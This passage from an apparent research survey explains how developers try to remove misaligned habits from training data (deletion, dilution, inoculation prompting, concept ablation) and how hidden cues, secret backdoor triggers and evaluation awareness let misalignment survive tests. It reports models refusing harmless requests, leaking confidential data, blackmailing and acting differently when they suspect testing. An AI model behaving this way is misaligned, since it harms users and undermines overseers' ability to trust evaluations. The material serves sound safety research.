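| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that most of the habits were already in the checkpoint as parts of an assistant character, and that SFT mainly led the model to adopt this character more consistently. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the habits, although such data contain few feelings to validate and few political questions. But refusal didn't increase with coding data, and it reappeared when they added the examples that their methods had linked to refusal. SFT therefore seems to have taught refusal, which would explain why deleting examples worked for it.

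This explanation doesn't cover everything. The tests suggest that SFT also taught the model to validate feelings, but deletion didn't remove that habit. Deletion worked somewhat better when training started from a checkpoint before mid-training. The fine-tuned model also gave usable answers only about 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version, so some of the habits may have become more common only because the model behaved like an assistant more often.

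If a behaviour comes from pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues think blackmail does, deleting SFT examples is unlikely to remove its cause. The developer would have to filter the pretraining data, which reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

### Deleting only the harmful actions

A developer may know which actions in the data are harmful and want to keep the rest. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this with synthetic records of agents using tools. In one record, an agent analysing students' test results also lowers the priority of an unrelated program on the same computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records and then removed the harmful steps to make a filtered set. It also wrote a separate set of records, harmless from the start, for the same tasks.

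Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records from each set and measured how often it leaked confidential information in the agentic misalignment evaluation.

| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
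| Harmful steps left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write adversarial records affected each record as a whole, perhaps through the choice of tools or the order of the calls. The experiments don't identify which features cause the effect.

Gemini's records that were harmless from the start raised leaking by 10.9 points, more than half of the 20.0-point increase from the filtered ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on tool calls without any reasoning, which is common to all of Dixit's synthetic sets. The results also come from only one model and one test prompt. Even so, a developer with data like these would probably do better to generate new records than to edit the old ones.

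### Diluting the bad examples

Adding good examples is easier than finding all the bad ones. Dilution also happens unintentionally, because harmful examples that slip into a large training set are usually a small part of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment*.

The first experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions for emergent misalignment, but it gave some when the same questions were connected with the sea. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time for a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time for a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. Neither user asked for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than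 adding poison to fish recipes. Its accuracy on a test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

The next mixture combined insecure code with helpful chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% with a system prompt that contained instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, but no request for harm. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% on the usual questions and 31.2% with the system prompt.

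Adding more chat data did surprisingly little to reduce misalignment under the coding prompt. With 90% insecure code and 10% chat, GPT-4o's rate was 25.0% under the coding prompt but below 0.4% without it, so even this small share of chat hid the misalignment from the usual test. Raising the share of chat to 80% lowered the rate under the coding prompt by less than 3 points. GPT-4.1's rate fell further, from 43.3% to 31.2%. On individual questions, more dilution sometimes increased misalignment. For example, when offered one wish, GPT-4o was misaligned more often at some intermediate mixtures than at others with more insecure code.

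The model can fit such a mixture by behaving badly in contexts that resemble code and well in chat. The chat examples don't contradict this rule, because they contain no coding prompts with good answers. Likewise, the recipes included no safe fish dishes. Adding a few would presumably have weakened the link between fish and harm more than adding many recipes for other food.

Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under the coding prompt. In Rosser and Lee's check, the judge left 163 pieces of financial advice among the remaining 6,000 examples (2.7%). The misalignment rate was zero on the usual questions, but this doesn't rule out misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the financial data.

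### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who finds the problem late may want to correct the model instead of starting again. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

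The ratio makes this result sound worse than it is, since 0.41% is about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models). The original GPT-4o gave none, so some conditional misalignment remained. But training afterwards lowered the rate both with and without the cue, whereas the mixtures lowered it mainly without the cue. The order of the data or the amount of chat may explain the difference.

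Good data may remove less of the behaviour when the failing cases are less like chat. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to exploit rewards. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Asking for the trait during training

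Inoculation prompting leaves the bad responses in the data and changes the prompts. A developer trains the model with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then uses the model without that instruction. In the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training response answered a mathematics question in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits from such data. When the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" was added to each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

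Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. When a language model is trained to produce a token to which it assigns probability p, the score that determines p receives a gradient of 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the gradient on its score drops from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then does little to make the model more Spanish in general, but the capitals are still unexpected, so their gradient stays large.

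The content of the instruction matters. In experiments on insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws in the code reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as the direct instruction. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

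Inoculation with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from reward hacking, and from a dataset of unusual tastes in art and music. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt.

Inoculation prompting could also weaken a backdoor that the developer hadn't identified. The researchers trained a model on insecure code that appeared only after a secret trigger. An inoculation prompt made the trigger much less effective. It stated that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token, without naming the token.

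### Inoculation or just a different prompt?

A fixed prompt could lower the rate without any inoculation, because a model may tie everything it learns to a sentence that stays the same throughout training. Removing that sentence at test time might then seem to suppress the trait, whatever the sentence says.

Dubiński and colleagues cite concurrent work that makes this argument. In its experiments, irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits, and the usual inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Using many rewordings of the prompt restored wanted traits, but often restored some of the unwanted behaviour too.

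This can't explain every result, since Tan and colleagues' similarly worded prompt was just as constant and didn't work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used documents to tie misbehaviour to a made-up tag. In another control, training models with the same system prompts but without the documents didn't reduce misalignment. On questions outside the advice topics, the misalignment rate was 41% in this control and 17% with one set of documents.

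The tag was meant to avoid the everyday associations of an ordinary prompt, but it did no better than inoculation prompting with 64 rewordings. Even without the tag, similar prompts could still increase misalignment. The results for a 120-billion-parameter model didn't carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family.

### Cues that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues found that the trait they had suppressed was fairly easy to bring back. Telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could make it broadly misaligned, although their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code". Either prompt is an odd trigger, because neither is an instruction to be malicious and neither appeared in training.

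Dubiński and colleagues found more innocent triggers. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt, and the resulting model became misaligned when a system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

In another experiment, they used a dataset of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a question asked for this format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close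 to 100%, so inoculation had made the cued behaviour stronger than it was in the untreated models.

Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona. The effect of one prompt ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for prompts worded very similarly to it, so the choice of inoculation prompt can matter a lot.

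A dataset can also accidentally contain something like an inoculation. In the original research on emergent misalignment, insecure code appeared safe to train on when users said they needed it for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions after such training. When they framed the questions as material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, though in GPT-4o it was only 0.3%.

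In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the cues that bring the behaviour back have in common. Their inoculated versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. That prompt openly asks for malice, so some of the misaligned answers it produced may reflect obedience, but less direct prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

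For each prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of the prompts' text. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. A cue's wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents it. The result is only a correlation, but a developer could use the similarity of activations to rank candidate prompts for testing once they had thought of the candidates.

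*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attempted repair that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to respond as it does without the prompt. This training explicitly covers the known cue. Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training worked better on trained cues than on others, so the repair would also need testing with different prompts.

### On-policy data and reasoning

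Most of these experiments trained a model on responses from another source. If the model is instead trained on its own responses to the inoculation prompt, the prompt already accounts for those responses, so training should link less of the behaviour to the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asks for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained GPT-4.1 either on its own wrong answers or on Qwen3-32B's. A model's own responses give an average gradient of zero, so they discarded every response that contained a word starting with "a" to make the data slightly different from the model's normal output.

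When the inoculation prompt was restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With a similar prompt or one of opposite meaning, the version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. Training on the model's own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In a wider comparison, conditional misalignment in both of these models increased as the training data became less probable under the model, which fits Tan and colleagues' explanation.

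Reasoning in the training data may also help, because it can give a harmless explanation for the bad response, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. After training on answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and the data included its reasoning. With the reasoning text removed and its empty tags left in place, the rate rose to only 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the format or the answers that Qwen wrote after reasoning.

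These findings may explain why inoculation seems to work in Anthropic's production RL, which uses on-policy data with reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%, but this figure only covers the model's behaviour without the inoculation prompt.

### Changing the learning and leaving the data alone

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* presents a method that changes neither the prompts nor the responses. A developer first finds directions in the model's activations that correspond to undesired concepts. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is an activation vector, fine-tuning replaces h with

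h − (h · v)v.

This removes the part of h that lies along v. The model then can't reduce its training loss by using the concept in that form, and has to fit the data in another way. On emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned responses to general questions by a factor of ten without worsening performance on the training task.

Unlike inoculation, the method adds no constant sentence that could become a trigger. But the original data still contain their own cues, such as code, so the behaviour could persist on prompts that resemble the data even after a tenfold reduction on general questions. The method also depends on choosing the right direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing the wrong one made a model more misaligned, though that experiment removed it after training.

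### Harm from examples that are good in their own context

All these remedies assume that some of the data are bad. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on examples that were appropriate in their original context, and the models repeated the behaviour in contexts where it was harmful. The researchers had removed the few training examples that a judge considered misaligned, so an ordinary filter would have found little to delete.

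| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Fair treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Private user data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

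The ranges cover the four models. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. The behaviour looks like conditional misalignment, but the cue comes from a context that was harmless in training.

Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training examples, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Paraphrasing the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also found a weaker effect with Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They picked out 391 examples of choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants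 to avoid, than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

The researchers' explanation is that the original model represents the two kinds of question similarly. In a linear layer, an input h gives the output hW, so changing the weights by ΔW during training shifts the output by hΔW. The outputs for similar inputs therefore shift similarly, whether or not the new behaviour is appropriate for them. Bakman and colleagues tested this directly by making the training questions' representations less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment in most cases, although the models also fitted the training data somewhat less well.

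General safety data didn't reliably help. On the privacy task, misalignment stayed high even when the researchers added 4,000 safety examples to the 1,000 training examples. Adding 50 good answers to questions about private data brought misalignment back to the original rate. Those 50 examples are explicit coverage, and a developer could write them only after realising that lessons about research data would affect advice about users' privacy.

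## How can a developer tell whether a behaviour is gone or only missing from the tests?

In Bakman and colleagues' experiment, the models that became careless with private data almost never failed the usual test for emergent misalignment. Passing a test is still evidence that a model behaves well in the situations the test covers, but it doesn't show that the model behaves well elsewhere.

### What a clean result proves

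Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run of a test, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean runs would have been less than 5%.

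The bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a cue appears in 0.1% of the test prompts, and the model misbehaves 20% of the time when the cue is present and never otherwise. On average, 300 runs contain 0.3 prompts with the cue and 0.06 failures. The test would show no failures about 94% of the time, and the developer would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If every prompt contained the cue, 14 runs would be enough.

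The cue may also be more common in real use. If 10% of a customer's prompts contain it, the model misbehaves on 2% of that customer's prompts, which is twice the bound from the test.

The runs may also not be independent. If the model either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, 300 runs split evenly across ten scenarios provide only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it misbehaves is then 26%. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound after 300 clean runs doubles to 2%.

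### Cues that nobody intended

A developer may not know which cues to test, whereas the researchers who studied conditional misalignment had a good idea because they had chosen the bad data. Post-training data usually come from many separate datasets, each built to teach one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or writing code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these datasets show a model what to do but rarely show the full range of situations in which to do it. The model may then tie the behaviour to accidental features of a dataset's format or wording. The paper calls this chunky post-training because the data come in distinct chunks.

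For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In a test of many wordings of a similar question, each tried 20 times, Haiku never rejected the sum when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" and always rejected it when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" Twenty clean runs with "true" would give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, yet the failure rate with "correct" was 100%.

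Data meant to correct a fault can create cues in the same way. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data is all public, was trained on several examples of refusing to give technical details about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues found that the model learned to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about that phone instead of learning to refuse requests for confidential information.

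### Searching for failures

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find failures like these. It only needs access to the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. The developer supplies a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate. SURF also needs a list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. The search then repeats five steps:

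1. Draw up to five attributes for each new prompt. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely.
2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all the chosen attributes. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. Add the new results to the best ones from earlier rounds, and keep only the highest-scoring.
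5. Recalculate the attribute weights and start again.

The weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j],

where the sum runs over the prompts that SURF has kept, s_j is the score for prompt j, and A_j is the set of attributes used to write it. Suppose SURF has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. An attribute shared by the first two has a weight of 170, and one that appears only in the third has a weight of 40. In the next round, SURF is more than four times as likely to draw the shared attribute. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each one settled on different kinds of prompt.

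They searched for five behaviours that are often useful but were out of place in responses to these prompts. The table gives the percentage of 75 selected outputs that violated the rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs, such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
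| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These figures describe what the search found, not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The 100% for Sonnet 4.5 means that the search found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, such as a request for a PHP function to purchase vouchers. At typical settings, SURF generates tens of thousands of prompts to find them. A low figure can mean either that the model applies the behaviour appropriately or that the search worked badly. Murray and colleagues mention both possibilities for mathematics.

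The failures were reproducible. The researchers reworded 45 of the best prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. Apart from mathematics, the average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced them only slightly. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made the failures much rarer but didn't eliminate them. A developer should therefore test a model with the system prompt it will have in use, and also without one if customers can remove it.

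SURF can only combine attributes on its list, and Murray and colleagues used it only on single responses. That setup would not have found the blackmail, which required the model to read emails and act on them over several steps.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

A second tool, TURF, starts from a failure and looks for its source in the training data. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3's 940,000 SFT examples. They first had a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and then grouped the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning. For each failure, TURF takes four steps:

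1. One model describes the bad response without seeing the rubric. Another model, which does see the rubric, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. When a single model did both jobs, it tended to give descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which only repeat the rubric.
2. For each of these descriptions, TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are closest in meaning.
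3. It looks up the prompts that go with those training responses and counts how often each prompt cluster appears.
4. It matches the features of the failing prompt to the clusters. The feature whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered with code when a prompt used formal vocabulary, even if nobody had asked for it. TURF's count for highly formal vocabulary was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

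A count like this only shows a correlation. It also isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature that most prompts share could get a high count for almost any behaviour. A developer can test whether the suspected feature affects the behaviour by changing it in the prompt while keeping the task the same.

Murray and colleagues did this with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 65% of the responses use a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others. Tülu 3 can't run the library, so it sometimes makes up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

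They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which ask for answers like "YES" or "No". Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on Tülu 3's data, hardly changed, so the new style probably didn't just make the questions harder.

### Changing the data and training again

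Changing the prompt shows that a feature affects the model, but not which training examples taught it to respond that way. Murray and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model to find out. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples pair a question containing a false claim about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with a response rejecting the claim. The model had learned to reject true claims in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

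The researchers trained models with different numbers of these rejections and of correct answers about real inventors. Models trained with fewer rejections or more correct answers denied fewer true claims, and all the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. Removing the larger dataset that contained the rejections, about 11,000 examples of pushing back against users, also lowered the background rate of denials. A habit can therefore depend on several datasets at once.

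A simpler experiment used the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ended 93% of the answers to two-part mathematics problems in Tülu 3's data. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it. When the researchers varied how many training examples contained it, how often the models used it also varied.

Deletion worked better here than for most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied, which they think the model already had before SFT. If retraining without the suspected examples makes no difference, the behaviour may come from an earlier stage of training or from examples the tool didn't find.

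The retraining experiments didn't include RL. In Tülu 3's released checkpoints, the later training stages (preference training and RL) strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. Larger models, including the 405-billion-parameter version, also had these habits.

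### A test plan for a corrective dataset

A model may tie the good behaviour to the format of the corrective training data. If the blackmail rate falls after a developer trains a model on advice or honeypot conversations written to stop blackmail, the following tests help rule out other explanations.

| Test | False conclusion it guards against | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The trained cases | The data don't generalise | The model never learned them in the first place |
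| New cases of the same kind | The model has learned the intended behaviour | It has memorised the examples |
| A different kind of situation | The whole fault is gone | Only one form of it is gone |
| Matched prompts with and without cues from the training data | The behaviour is gone | It now depends on a cue |
| Capability checks, including harmless requests and ordinary instructions | The model has become safer | It has become less capable or refuses more of everything |
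| A baseline with untargeted training | The content of the dataset made the difference | Almost any training would have worked |
| Several training seeds | The dataset works reliably | One training run was lucky |
| A repeat after later training | The released model will behave like the tested one | Later training has eroded the fix |

The matched prompts should vary cues from the data that caused the fault, if the developer has it, and from the corrective data. Bad behaviour may return when a cue from the original data is present, and good behaviour may disappear when a cue from the corrective data is absent. For example, if every honeypot in training delivered the threat of replacement by email, a matched test could put the same threat in a calendar entry.

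Testing cues one at a time also takes few runs. With 20 runs per cue, a developer can test 50 candidate cues in 1,000 runs, and a cue that causes failure 20% of the time has about a 99% chance of producing at least one failure in its 20 runs. The difficulty is thinking of the right cues, but a search like SURF or a count like TURF's can suggest some.

Testing one trained model 300 times measures that model, but it gives little evidence about what another training run on the same dataset would produce. Runs can differ in their seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If three runs with different seeds all produce good models, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would go wrong is still 63%. With five runs, it is 45%. A few runs can therefore reveal a very unreliable method, but they can't show that a method is reliable. A developer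 who will release only one model may reasonably put more effort into testing that model, as long as they don't make strong claims about the dataset.

At least one test should stay unused until the developer has chosen a dataset. Suppose a developer tries 20 datasets that all leave the true failure rate at 5%, and tests each resulting model 50 times. Any one model has an 8% chance of showing no failures, but there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If the developer picks that model, its result is very weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, even though none of the models trained on the test.

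Kutasov and colleagues describe a process in which this could happen. They recommend trying solutions until one generalises to a held-out evaluation, then applying it to a large training run and watching for unexpected effects. The large run is a better check if it includes tests that weren't used to choose the solution.

### What developers say about their own tests

Kutasov and colleagues give the clearest account of overlap between training and an evaluation. They state that, as of May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only production models ever trained on scenarios like the honeypots. They also write that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety in all possible situations.

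Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting". Contamination means test material has entered the training data, and Goodharting means optimising for a measure until it no longer tracks what the developer cares about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. It mainly claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, its main claim is only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This caution makes sense because a clean result on a broad set of prompts is much stronger evidence against a fault that appears everywhere than against one that needs a rare cue.

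The newest system cards, from November 2026, also report more signs that models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because it suspects more often that it is being tested.

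According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.
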